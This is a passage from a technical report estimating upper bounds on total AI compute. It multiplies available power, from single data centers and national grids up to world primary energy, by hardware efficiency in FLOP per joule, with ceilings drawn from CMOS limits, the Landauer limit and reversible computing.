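# Upper bounds on total AI compute from energy supply and efficiency ceilings

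## What is being bounded, and the quantities involved

A given chip performs only so many operations for each unit of energy it draws, so a limited supply of energy can support only a limited amount of AI computation, or "compute". An upper bound on total AI compute is an estimate of that limit. Multiplying the available power by the efficiency of the best hardware that physics or engineering seems to allow gives the highest rate of computation that AI could sustain. Writers on the long-run effects of AI use these bounds to estimate how many AI systems could run at once, and whether a shortage of energy would slow an economy that ran on them. The bounds differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), mostly because the assumed energy supply ranges from today's power stations to the whole output of the Sun.

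### Watts, joules and FLOP

A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Electricity use in the European Union averages about 700 watts per resident, based on the daily figure in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The same article cites an estimate of 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT question. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so the question uses about 1,100 joules, enough to run a brain for just under a minute.

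Computer scientists count arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. In this report, 1e12 means a 1 followed by twelve zeros. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures the speed of a machine or data center. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) assumes that training a leading model of 2026 takes 3e26 FLOP. Since a watt is a rate of energy use, a power supply limits FLOP/s, and it limits total FLOP only for a specified running time.

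FLOP/J, the number of operations per joule, relates computation to energy use. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) lists an NVIDIA server that draws up to 10,200 watts and has eight AI processors, each performing about 1e15 FLOP/s. That is just under 8e11 FLOP/J, so 1e12 FLOP/J is a fair round number for current hardware.

### The basic formula

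With those units the whole method fits on one line:

total compute (FLOP/s) = power (W) × compute share × efficiency (FLOP/J) ÷ PUE

The power budget is the average number of watts that a source can supply continuously, and the compute share is the fraction of that budget that goes to AI. Sharma's formula has the same form but splits the compute share into two factors, the fraction of all power that goes to computing and the fraction of computing that is AI. Dividing total AI compute by the computation of one human brain, which most authors take to be 1e15 or 1e16 FLOP/s, gives brain-equivalents. Sharma offers these as a rough yardstick and does not claim that this many FLOP/s of silicon would reproduce a mind.

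Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power divided by the power its computers use. Cooling takes a large part of the electricity that doesn't reach the computers, and the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Energy demand from AI* also lists lighting and office equipment for on-site staff. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses a default PUE at peak load of about 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. At a PUE of 1.3, about 77% of the electricity reaches the computers.

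PUE accounts for only part of the difference between a chip's power use and the whole facility's. AI processors (GPUs) share their servers with ordinary processors, storage and network links, which Epoch AI treats as separate layers within the computers' own consumption. GPUs take only about 40% of the power in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. An efficiency figure for the bare chip should therefore be divided by about 2.5 instead of 1.3, and a figure for the whole facility needs no division. Sharma counts cooling twice, because he sets his efficiency at 1e12 FLOP/J partly to allow for it and then also divides by a PUE of 1.3. This lowers his total by less than a quarter, which is small compared with the possible error in his brain figure, a factor of ten in either direction. Confusing chip efficiency with facility efficiency would change the total more, by a factor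 of about 2.5.

### The Kardashev scale and the origin of the method

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by the power they use, because he wanted to know how strong a radio signal each could send. His Type I civilization used about as much power as humanity did at the time, roughly 4e12 watts. Type II used the output of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. Later authors changed the thresholds, and the common version now sets Type I at 1e16 watts, Type II at 1e26 and Type III at 1e36. Values in between are given by the index K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. World energy supply averaged 1.9e13 watts in 2025, which Gurses converts to K = 0.73. Because the index is logarithmic, power use would still have to grow about 500-fold to reach Type I, which makes it odd that Sharma describes humanity as roughly three-quarters of the way there.

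Kardashev converted watts into bits per second only for radio. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, characterized a living thing by the power it dissipates divided by the minimum heat released by erasing one bit at its temperature. This is the formula above with efficiency set at a physical limit. Bradbury (1999) sized a "Matrioshka brain", nested shells of computers around a star, at 1e42 operations per second, from 1e26 watts at 1e-16 joules per operation. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculated how many bits a shell around the Sun could erase each second. Neither Bradbury nor Sandberg counted in FLOP, and one FLOP takes many elementary switching events, so comparing their totals with modern ones requires a conversion.

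### Electricity and primary energy

World energy statistics usually count primary energy, which is energy as extracted or captured, such as the heat in coal, before the losses of turning it into electricity. FLOP/J figures are per joule of electricity, and the two are easy to mix up when calculating a bound.

Gurses has the numbers for 2025. Data centers used 1.75 exajoules (1.75e18 joules) of electricity, an average of 55 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). World energy supply was 600.3 exajoules. The quotient is 0.3%, but it has electricity on top and mostly fuel underneath. Delivering one unit of electricity took about 2.3 units of primary energy, Gurses estimates, with a plausible range of 2.2 to 2.5. On that footing data centers drew about 130 GW, or 0.7% of the world's supply. The gap matters as soon as someone asks how much room is left. A share of 0.3% suggests that data centers could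 grow about 340-fold before they used all the energy there is, and a share of 0.7% leaves room for about 150-fold. (Our World in Data has yet another percentage, 1.5%, for the same consumption as a share of the world's electricity alone.)

The factor of 2.3 depends on the mix of power stations. Gurses assumes 38% efficiency for fossil plants and 33% for nuclear ones, adds grid losses of 6.5%, and counts wind and solar power by their electrical output, as the official statistics do. Under these conventions, a data center running on solar power has a factor close to 1, and one running on coal has a factor of about 2.8. If the world's grids moved from coal to solar, data centers' share of primary energy would fall even if they used the same amount of electricity.

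Sharma twice treats electricity and primary energy as interchangeable. He divides data centers' electricity use by primary energy to get a share of 0.24% in 2024. Then, for a world that spends all its energy on computing, he multiplies 2e13 watts of primary power by an efficiency defined per joule of electricity to get 2e25 FLOP/s. Dividing by 2.3 to account for conversion losses gives about 9e24 FLOP/s. This difference of roughly a factor of two might change conclusions about the next decade or two, though not about Type II civilizations.

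### A worked example for 2025

Using the formula to convert the 55 GW into AI compute requires an estimate of AI's share of that power. According to Our World in Data, which uses IEA figures, AI-focused data centers used 155 of the 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) that all data centers consumed in 2025, or 32%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average power of all data centers | 1.75 exajoules over one year | 55 GW |
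| Part that goes to AI | × 0.32 | 17.6 GW |
| Part that reaches the computers | ÷ 1.3 | 13.5 GW |
| Compute | × 1e12 FLOP/J | 1.4e22 FLOP/s |
| Brain-equivalents at 1e15 FLOP/s each | ÷ 1e15 | 14 million |
| Brain-equivalents at 1e16 FLOP/s each | ÷ 1e16 | 1.4 million |

At that speed, all the AI data centers of 2025 together would get through Sharma's 3e26-FLOP training run in about six hours.

The market-research firm Gartner (2026) gives a lower total for 2025, 447 TWh, and Tom's Hardware reports that Gartner attributes only about 20% of it to AI-optimized servers, compared with the 32% used here. The shares differ partly because Gartner lists cooling separately, while the IEA figure covers whole AI facilities, including their cooling. In Gartner's numbers, AI's share of server electricity alone is also about a third. A calculation that starts from Gartner's 20% should therefore skip the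 division by PUE, which gives 1.0e22 FLOP/s.

The total for all data centers is less certain. S&P Global estimates about 788 TWh for 2025, while the IEA estimates 485 TWh. Our World in Data attributes most of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA excludes, and says the rest is probably due to differences in method.

The 17.6 GW in the table is average consumption over twelve months, while Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW is capacity at year's end. The estimate covers the power needed to run every AI chip sold through the end of 2025 at maximum rated draw, including cooling and other overheads. Average consumption is lower because chips seldom run at maximum draw, and many of these reached their owners late in the year or were still on the way. The formula gives a sensible answer with either figure, as long as the reader knows which was used.

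### Bounds, forecasts and speed

The figure of 1.4e22 FLOP/s describes machines that exist, but it assumes that they compute all year at the stated efficiency. Sharma calls his 2024 version of the figure a physical-capacity ceiling. A full upper bound instead assumes that all energy goes to computing (a compute share of 1), ignores overheads and uses the efficiency ceiling, the highest FLOP/J that a given kind of hardware could ever reach. Nobody who calculates this bound expects it to be reached, since people also need energy to heat houses and grow food. Gurses likewise cautions that the realized rate is lower than his totals.

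A bound is useful mainly for ruling out scenarios. For example, it rules out one that needs 1e27 FLOP/s from today's energy supply with today's chips, because the whole supply would yield about 9e24. A scenario that needs 1e24 is within the bound, but that doesn't show that anyone would pay for it or could manufacture the chips.

Sharma's total assumes that the world uses all its energy for computing, which puts an upper bound on power. It also holds hardware efficiency at the 2026 level, so the total is an upper bound only if chips stop improving. Much of the disagreement between published totals comes from the efficiency each author assumes instead.

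The bounds so far cap the level compute can reach, but not how fast the world can approach it. Sandberg expected competition to drive exponential growth in information processing until it met the limits of physics and technology, or entered some other regime. We can't infer from those limits how many power stations, grid connections and chip factories people can build in a year.

Supply constraints already limit how fast AI's electricity use can grow, though its total use is still far below the limit on level. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, while total electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects AI-focused use to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year, half the 2025 pace. It thinks much faster growth has become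 less likely because grid connections, gas turbines and high-bandwidth memory are all in short supply. In the same projection, data centers of every kind use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030.

Fast growth also reduces how much an error in the ceiling changes the estimated date of reaching it. At 50% a year, a ceiling ten times higher takes less than six extra years to reach. Misjudging the efficiency of future chips by a factor of ten therefore shifts the date by less than six years, provided that growth holds at 50% until the ceiling is reached. At 25% a year, the same error shifts the date by about ten years.

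## How much computation one joule can buy

Estimates of FLOP/J range from about 1e12 for the AI chips of 2026 to about 3e19 for an ideal computer that still erases information at room temperature. One estimate of the ceiling for CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all present chips, is roughly 5e15. The same power station would support 30 million times more compute at the highest efficiency than at the lowest.

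### Chips in 2026

A chip's FLOP/J depends heavily on precision, which is the number of bits it uses for each number. A 4-bit format can represent only sixteen different values, but multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes far less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit ones. NVIDIA publishes the combined speed of 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which entered volume production in 2026, in a data center of 100 megawatts. Dividing speed by power gives these efficiencies:

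| Precision | Rated speed of the site (FLOP/s) | FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 2e21 | 2e13 |
| 4-bit | 1.4e21 | 1.4e13 |
| 8-bit | 7e20 | 7e12 |
| 16-bit | 1.6e20 | 1.6e12 |
| 64-bit | 1.3e18 | 1.3e10 |

The sparse rating counts multiplications by zero that the chip can skip, so it overstates the speed for a model with few zeros.

If the 100 megawatts cover the whole site, each chip gets 2,500 watts, including its share of cooling and networking. Sharma puts the chip's own maximum at 1,800 to 2,300 watts, which leaves improbably little for everything else. NVIDIA may be assuming that the chips run below their maximum power, and the table's figures are probably a little generous.

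Much of the recent gain in FLOP/J came from lower precision. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives about 1.4e12 FLOP/J for the H100, a leading AI chip of that year, on 16-bit numbers. Rubin's 16-bit speed and Sharma's wattages give 1.7e12 to 2.2e12 for the bare chip, an improvement of only 20% to 55%. At 4 bits, Sharma's table shows Rubin as less efficient than its predecessor, Blackwell, but his Blackwell figure of 4e13 seems to be twice too high. Tom's Hardware reports a ratio between the two chips that implies 1e16 FLOP/s for Blackwell, or 1e13 FLOP/J at the 1,000 watts Sharma gives. Counting skipped zeros would raise that only to 2e13.

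Single-number estimates of current hardware's efficiency can differ by a factor of ten. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses about 1e13 FLOP/J, which is close to the 4-bit and 8-bit ratings. Sharma's 1e12 is lower because it allows for losses to memory, networks and cooling. Every total changes by the same factor. At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain-equivalent, the AI data centers of 2025 would come to 140 million brain-equivalents with Forethought's figure and 14 million with Sharma's.

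### Why chips fall short of their ratings

A chip's rating assumes that all its arithmetic units work all the time. In practice they often wait for data, and AI training sometimes uses less than half of a chip's capacity, according to *Architecture, Simulation and Software Stack to Support Post-CMOS Accelerators* (2025).

Moving data also takes energy. Ho and colleagues list typical values of about 150 femtojoules (fJ, or 1e-15 joules) for one 16-bit operation and about 5,000 fJ for reading a single bit from external memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about as much energy as 500 operations. A chip gets near its rated efficiency only when it uses each number hundreds of times after fetching it. That is feasible in training, where the chip processes many examples at once, but much harder when a chatbot answers one person.

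Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a large shortfall when running a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on an NVIDIA B300 with 8-bit numbers. The chip used 994 millijoules per token (the word fragment a language model produces at each step) with one user and 347 with sixteen. Each token takes 7.2e9 FLOP, so the chip achieved between 7e9 and 2e10 FLOP/J, 50 to 140 times less than Sharma's figure. The arithmetic accounted for less than 0.3% of the energy. They attribute the rest to software layers, which add more than a millisecond to every token, and to fetching gigabytes of model weights and conversation history from external memory each time.

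This is close to a worst case, since operators can run large models for many users at once. The two authors also work for Exstill, a start-up designing a rival chip. They estimate that better-tuned software would cut the gap by about half. Still, the loss seems to come from the design of general-purpose chips rather than from physics. In Exstill's simulations, a chip that keeps the model and the conversation beside the arithmetic circuits reaches about 2.4e12 FLOP/J on the same model.

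Exstill's figure for 8-bit arithmetic alone, without data movement, works out to 8e12 FLOP/J. Rubin's 8-bit rating is 7e12 FLOP/J, which leaves almost no energy for anything besides arithmetic. Ratings are therefore suitable for an upper bound on today's hardware, while Sharma's 1e12 FLOP/J is a better guess at what a well-used data center delivers.

### The ceiling for CMOS

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become by adding up two losses. A transistor releases heat when it switches, and the wires between transistors take energy to charge, which turns into heat when they discharge:

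energy per FLOP = (heat per switch × switches per FLOP) + (wire capacitance × voltage²)

Capacitance measures how much charge the wires hold at a given voltage, and it grows with their total length. Each input has a range. A 4-bit operation might switch 30 transistors in a very lean design or 3,000 in one with a lot of control circuitry, and the voltage might be 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with roughly 0.7 today. Drawing random values from these ranges gave a geometric mean of 4.7e15 FLOP/J, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five), so roughly two-thirds of the results lie between 9e14 and 2.4e16 FLOP/J.

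Wires use about half of the energy when every input is at the geometric midpoint of its range. This energy use is hard to reduce. *Solid-state transcapacitor, a new gain element for logic, memory and interconnects* (2026) explains that the energy per unit of wire length depends on physical constants and the operating voltage, and that the transistors at either end limit how far the voltage can fall.

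The chip industry's 2022 roadmap projects that by 2037 capacitance per centimetre will stay level, voltage will fall only to 0.6 volts, and transistor spacing will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres. Ho and colleagues use these values as the pessimistic ends of their ranges. Putting all three into the wire term, with 300 wires per FLOP (the middle of their range for wires), gives about 2.4e14 FLOP/J, only 17 times Rubin's 4-bit rating. Reaching 4.7e15 FLOP/J would take much more progress than the roadmap projects.

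The estimate is also generous because it mostly counts wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out traffic to external memory, which was a major use of energy in the B300 measurements. But it covers only digital chips that represent data as electric charge and erase it as they go. Analogue computers, optical computers and chips that compute inside their own memory fall outside it and could in principle do better.

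Ho and colleagues put the ceiling at 4.7e15 FLOP/J for 4-bit operations, while the H100's rating of 1.4e12 FLOP/J is for 16-bit operations. To compare the two, they assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes sixteen times the energy of a 4-bit one. This lowers the ceiling to 2.9e14 FLOP/J at 16 bits, which is the 207-fold improvement on the H100 that they report. Dividing the 4-bit ceiling by the 16-bit rating would overstate the gain as more than 3,000-fold.

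Real chips save less energy from low precision than the square rule predicts. Rubin's rating rises about ninefold between 16 bits and 4 bits, compared with the sixteenfold the rule predicts. Efficiency could therefore still improve on Rubin's by about 180-fold at 16 bits and 340-fold at 4 bits. In their summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50- to 1,000-fold for the possible improvement over the H100. They also cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU efficiency at a fixed 32-bit precision. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 20 years.

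Any estimate that uses this ceiling also depends on its assumed numerical precision. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the 4-bit figure, rounded to 5e15 FLOP/J, as its central value, with 1.6e14 and 1e17 FLOP/J two standard deviations below and above. If future AI systems need 16-bit arithmetic, the central value is about sixteen times too high.

Nothing published in 2025 or 2026 seems to revise the estimate directly, though two papers from 2026 give much lower limits. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum for CMOS at around 100 fJ per operation, or 1e13 FLOP/J, and cites Ho and colleagues in support. But the minimum Ho and colleagues give is 0.2 fJ at 4 bits and 3.4 fJ at 16 bits. Rubin's 4-bit rating already works out at 71 fJ per operation for the whole site, so 100 fJ can't be a hard limit for low-precision arithmetic.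 *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) also says digital CMOS can't get below 100 fJ. It compares this with about 10,000 fJ for today's systems, which suggests that its limit includes the energy used to move data. A 100 fJ limit is more plausible for whole systems, but it doesn't contradict an estimate for arithmetic alone.

### The Landauer limit

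Any computer that erases information has to release some heat, whatever its components. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C:

1.38e-23 J/K × 300 K × 0.693 = 2.87e-21 J

One joule therefore pays for at most 3.5e20 erasures. The limit falls in proportion to temperature, which matters for computing in space. (Ho and colleagues give 4e-21 joules for this quantity, which is kT without the ln 2. The slip hardly affects their ceiling, because they take their range for the heat per switch from other studies.)

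Converting erasures into FLOP requires a guess at how many bits one operation erases. Forethought reasons that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits. It rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives about 3e19 FLOP/J. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, suggests that an N-bit operation erases between N and N log N bits. Using base-2 logarithms, that is 8 to 24 bits for an 8-bit operation, so Forethought's figure of 10 is near the low end.

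Ordinary circuits erase far more bits. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues started from has 28 logic blocks, most of which take in more bits than they output. An 8-bit multiplier of the same design would have about four times as many blocks and erase roughly 100 bits per multiplication. Ho and colleagues think that control circuits and other overheads add another factor of ten, which would bring the total to about 1,000 bits per multiplication.

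| Bits erased per 8-bit operation | FLOP/J at the Landauer limit | FLOP/J at 100 kT per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5e19 | 2.4e17 |
| 100 | 3.5e18 | 2.4e16 |
| 1,000 | 3.5e17 | 2.4e15 |

The right-hand column allows for reliability. If a circuit stored each bit with only kT ln 2 of energy, random thermal motion would keep flipping the bits. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* puts the practical minimum for dependable logic at about 100 kT per switch, which is 144 times the Landauer limit. At 100 kT per erasure and 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the ceiling drops to 2.4e15 FLOP/J. Under the square rule, the CMOS estimate for 8-bit operations is 1.2e15, about half as high. Most of the apparent room for improvement over CMOS depends on circuits that avoid almost all unnecessary erasures and can tolerate or correct frequent errors.

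Present chips are far from the values in either column. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design method for low-energy circuits, puts the switching energy of CMOS at about a million times the Landauer limit. When a conventional chip erases a bit, it dissipates all the electrical energy that represented it.

### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer loses information. The physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid losing information by copying out its answer and then running the computation backwards, which returns its working memory to the starting state. Such a computer has no minimum energy per operation if its time and memory are unlimited.

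To save energy in practice, the chip must also change its voltages gradually and recover the charge afterwards, which is called adiabatic switching. The heat from charging a wire is then inversely proportional to the time taken. A chip that runs at half speed uses half the energy per operation, so two of them do the work of one full-speed chip on half the power. Hannah Earley, a cofounder of the London start-up Vaire, made this argument for reversible AI chips in FirstPrinciples. By the same reasoning, a hundredfold gain in FLOP/J would require a hundred times as many chips for the same output.

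At 2023 prices, buying a second chip to halve the electricity bill would cost far more than it saves. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, so the second chip would cost $30,000 and save about $1,500. The trade improves if chips become very cheap or if energy becomes the scarce resource, as it is in the scenarios that upper bounds describe.

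Slowing down also saves energy only up to a point. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) reports simulations of one family of adiabatic circuits on a 16-nanometre process. The circuits used up to about five times less energy than conventional ones, but ran more slowly. Some charge stays trapped below the voltage at which the transistors conduct, and running more slowly doesn't recover it. Leakage also grows with the length of each cycle. The circuits need four synchronised power signals instead of a constant supply, and some gates need more transistors. An XOR gate takes twelve, twice the number that Ho and colleagues assume for conventional CMOS.

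Running a computation backwards also takes extra steps and memory. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, analysed a computer that saves copies of its state, called checkpoints, so it can retrace its path. Each additional checkpoint doubles the length of computation the machine can finish without erasing anything, but nearly triples the number of steps. Ten more checkpoints would allow a computation a thousand times longer, with up to 58 times as much work for each step of progress.

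Every step at a finite speed also wastes some energy, so the schedule that wastes the least usually includes a few erasures. With eight checkpoints, and an erasure that wastes fifty times as much energy as a reversible step, the best schedule for a long computation erases one checkpoint for every 22 steps of progress. If an erasure wastes less energy than a reversible step, it is best to erase every time. A reversible computer with a deadline and limited memory therefore still has a maximum FLOP/J, but this maximum depends on its components and, unlike the Landauer limit, can't be derived from a law of physics.

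Prototypes so far have shown only small savings. Vaire's Ice River chip, tested in August 2025, used around 30% less energy than a conventional chip performing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder, which is consistent with that saving, and 1.77 for a simpler array of capacitors. In May, Vaire told *Fortune* that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but Kahn (2025) noted that nobody had independently verified this. Ice River ran at 500 megahertz and contained only simple logic such as adders and shift registers. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had put most of its effort into the power supply, and that a second chip would aim for competitive speed, size and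 power use.

In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen research programmes that have built adiabatic test chips, none of which scaled up to commercial complexity. He blames the power supply. A reversible chip needs about as much power flowing in and out as a conventional chip consumes, so the supply has to store and return that energy around a billion times a second with very little loss. Ordinary inductors, the coils that store the energy, waste too much of it. He proposes superconducting inductors and calculates that one layer would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer. Converting an AI chip such as NVIDIA's B200 would take hundreds of layers.

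## Power available today, from a data center to the whole world

The largest AI data center can draw a little over a gigawatt. People use energy at an average rate of about 19 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), roughly 15,000 times as much. Published figures for the levels in between often mix capacity with average power. Capacity is the most that a site can draw or a power station can supply at one moment, while average power is the energy used in a year divided by the hours in a year. Sustained compute depends on average power, which for a whole country is less than half of capacity.

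### Single sites and all data centers

According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center by power in November 2026 was New Carlisle, an Amazon and Anthropic site with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

New Carlisle may not be the larger of the two. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and these two differ by only 10%. The estimates also leave out cooling. At Epoch AI's default PUEs, Colossus 2 would need more power in total, 1.32 GW compared with 1.24 GW for New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity.

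All these figures are capacities, and a site draws less whenever its chips wait for work. The IEA reports that the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of its rated maximum within a second. Operators also often request a larger grid connection than they initially need, then add servers over time. New Carlisle's yearly average must therefore be somewhat below 1.24 GW.

For data centers as a whole, the IEA's 55 GW for 2025 is already an average. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports a higher estimate from the Energy Institute's annual review, 788 TWh, which works out to 90 GW. Data centers could expand about 66-fold from 55 GW, or about 40-fold from 90 GW, before using all the world's electricity.

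### The American, Chinese and European grids

American power stations of at least one megawatt generated 4,429 TWh in 2025, according to *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Smaller solar installations, mostly on roofs, generated about 93 TWh. Together they averaged 516 GW. The larger stations had a capacity of 1,281 GW at the end of the year, two and a half times their average output.

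The capacity factor, the ratio of actual to maximum output, was about 40% for these stations. Some plants are built mainly to run on hot afternoons and produce less than 15% of what they could. Solar farms produce nothing at night. Large ones had 151 GW of capacity but supplied an average of 34 GW, or 6.7% of the electricity. At that rate, a gigawatt of new solar capacity would supply data centers with less than a quarter of a gigawatt on average.

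China used 10,400 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 1.19 TW. That is more than the EU, Russia, India and Japan combined, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). Its generating capacity was far larger, at 3.89 TW by the end of 2025, according to official data reported by CGTN (2026). Capacity passed 4 TW by the end of May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026).

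In the same data, Chinese power plants ran for an average of 3,119 hours, or 36% of the year. Multiplying 3.89 TW by 3,119 hours gives 12,100 TWh, about 17% more than China used. Much of the gap probably comes from plants that opened during the year, since capacity grew by 16%, and from plants under six megawatts, which the running-time figure excludes. Average running time fell by 312 hours from 2024, while solar capacity rose by 35%. China's capacity is growing about three times as fast as its electricity use, so capacity has become a poor guide to how much power the country has for computing.

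The European Union used about as much electricity in 2025 as the world's solar panels produced, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). The panels produced 2,778 TWh, an average of 317 GW. Multiplying the figure of 700 watts per resident by about 450 million residents gives nearly the same result.

Some of this power never reaches a customer. American suppliers sold 4,058 TWh in 2025, 8% less than the larger stations generated. Part of the difference is electricity that factories and other sites make for their own use, and part is lost as heat in the wires. Gurses puts worldwide grid losses at 6.5%. A data center beside a power station avoids most of these losses.

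### Spare capacity and reserves

Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so they have spare capacity at most other times. Demand in the 48 contiguous US states reached 759 GW on 29 July 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* (2025). That is about 240 GW above the country's average demand, and the difference is more than four times the power that all the world's data centers use.

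A data center that runs constantly can't use the whole gap, because it would also draw power on the hottest evening of the year. If it agrees to cut back at such times, the grid can accept it without new power stations. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, calculated how much demand the 22 largest US grid areas could add on these terms. Utility Dive reported the result as 76 GW if the new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly consumption, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. Those cuts equal about 22 and 88 hours of full-load consumption a year. The average interruption would last two hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data centers could unlock 76GW of US grid capacity through optional curtailment*.

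This looks like a very good trade for an AI company. Losing 1% of a year's computation is far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of total compute, and even the lower figure of 76 GW exceeds the average power use of all the world's data centers combined. A training run can save its progress and stop for two hours. Answering customers' requests is harder to interrupt, though a company with several sites can send some of that work elsewhere. The IEA recommends that grid operators explore "non-firm" connections, which let them interrupt supply, and encourage developers to be flexible in return for faster connection.

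But Duke's Nicholas Institute, which published the study, calls it a first-order estimate. The calculation compares new demand with the demand planners are prepared to serve across a whole grid area, but a particular site also needs power lines and transformers with spare capacity. Existing plants would also run for more hours and burn more fuel. Flexible use reduces the need to build power stations but doesn't add to the world's supply of primary energy.

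Grid operators keep some plants in reserve because power stations break down and demand sometimes exceeds the forecast. On a large grid, thousands of customers share that reserve, while a data center that generates its own power has to build its whole reserve itself. The IEA calculates that a site running on its own gas plants must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its power demand. A site the size of New Carlisle would need 1.6 to 2.1 GW of gas plants, at a time when turbines are scarce.

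China and the United States had similar margins of generating capacity over peak load in 2025, by a rough measure that leaves out wind and solar. China's load reached 1.55 TW on 14 July 2026, and the authorities didn't have to ask customers to cut back, according to Sxcoal's *China's power supply stable as summer peak enters critical phase, NEA*. Total capacity was about 2.6 times that load, but this ratio overstates the reserve. Wind and solar made up 1.84 TW of the 3.89 TW at the end of 2025, and an operator can't count on either at a given hour. The remaining 2.05 TW was about 36% above China's peak for 2025. The same subtraction for the United States leaves roughly 980 GW, or 29% above the peak of July 2025. Neither country could have used all of its margin, since some plants are always under repair and dams can run low.

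### Why one country's grid runs short first

Developers have proposed about 140 data centers in the United Kingdom that could together need 50 GW. That is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. The same 50 GW is only 1.4% of the world's electricity. Many of these projects will probably never go ahead, but the world total is still a poor guide to what one developer can build, because a British data center can't use spare generating capacity in China.

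The relevant grid can be smaller than a country. Most of Texas has its own, ERCOT, where load peaked at 91.1 GW on 22 July 2026, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). In one week of August, load averaged a record 74.5 GW, Utility Dive reported. That was 82% of the July peak, an average of only 17 GW below the highest load the grid had ever carried. A dozen sites the size of New Carlisle would have filled nearly all of that gap.

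Data centers also strain the power supply much more in some countries than in others. They accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. Worldwide, they accounted for about 9% of the growth, or about 70 TWh of 800 TWh.

When the local grid is full, a company can build in another country if that country permits it and the company's home government allows it to export the chips. A government that wants AI computing on its own soil is limited by its own grid. At Sharma's efficiency of 1e12 FLOP/J, all the electricity in the United States would support about 5e23 FLOP/s, a seventh of what the world's electricity would support. The world total limits all developers combined, and it would matter only once the grids open to them were full.

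### World electricity and primary energy

World electricity demand was 31,779 TWh in 2025, according to Ember figures in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). That is an average of 3.63 TW. The demand figure seems to include grid losses, because it nearly equals total generation, which was about 31,750 TWh if renewables' 10,730 TWh made up 33.8% of the total, as Ember reports. With losses of 6.5%, about 3.4 TW reached users.

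The world's primary energy supply is more than five times its electricity generation. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts primary energy at just over 600 exajoules, or 19 TW, of which fossil fuels supplied 86%. Roughly two-thirds of the total is lost as heat before it does anything useful. Evans and Nam report that electricity makes up only about 22% of the energy delivered to final users. Most of the rest is fuel for engines, boilers and furnaces.

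Suppose the world burned all of that fuel in power stations instead. Gurses's efficiency of 38% for fossil plants is enough to estimate the result:

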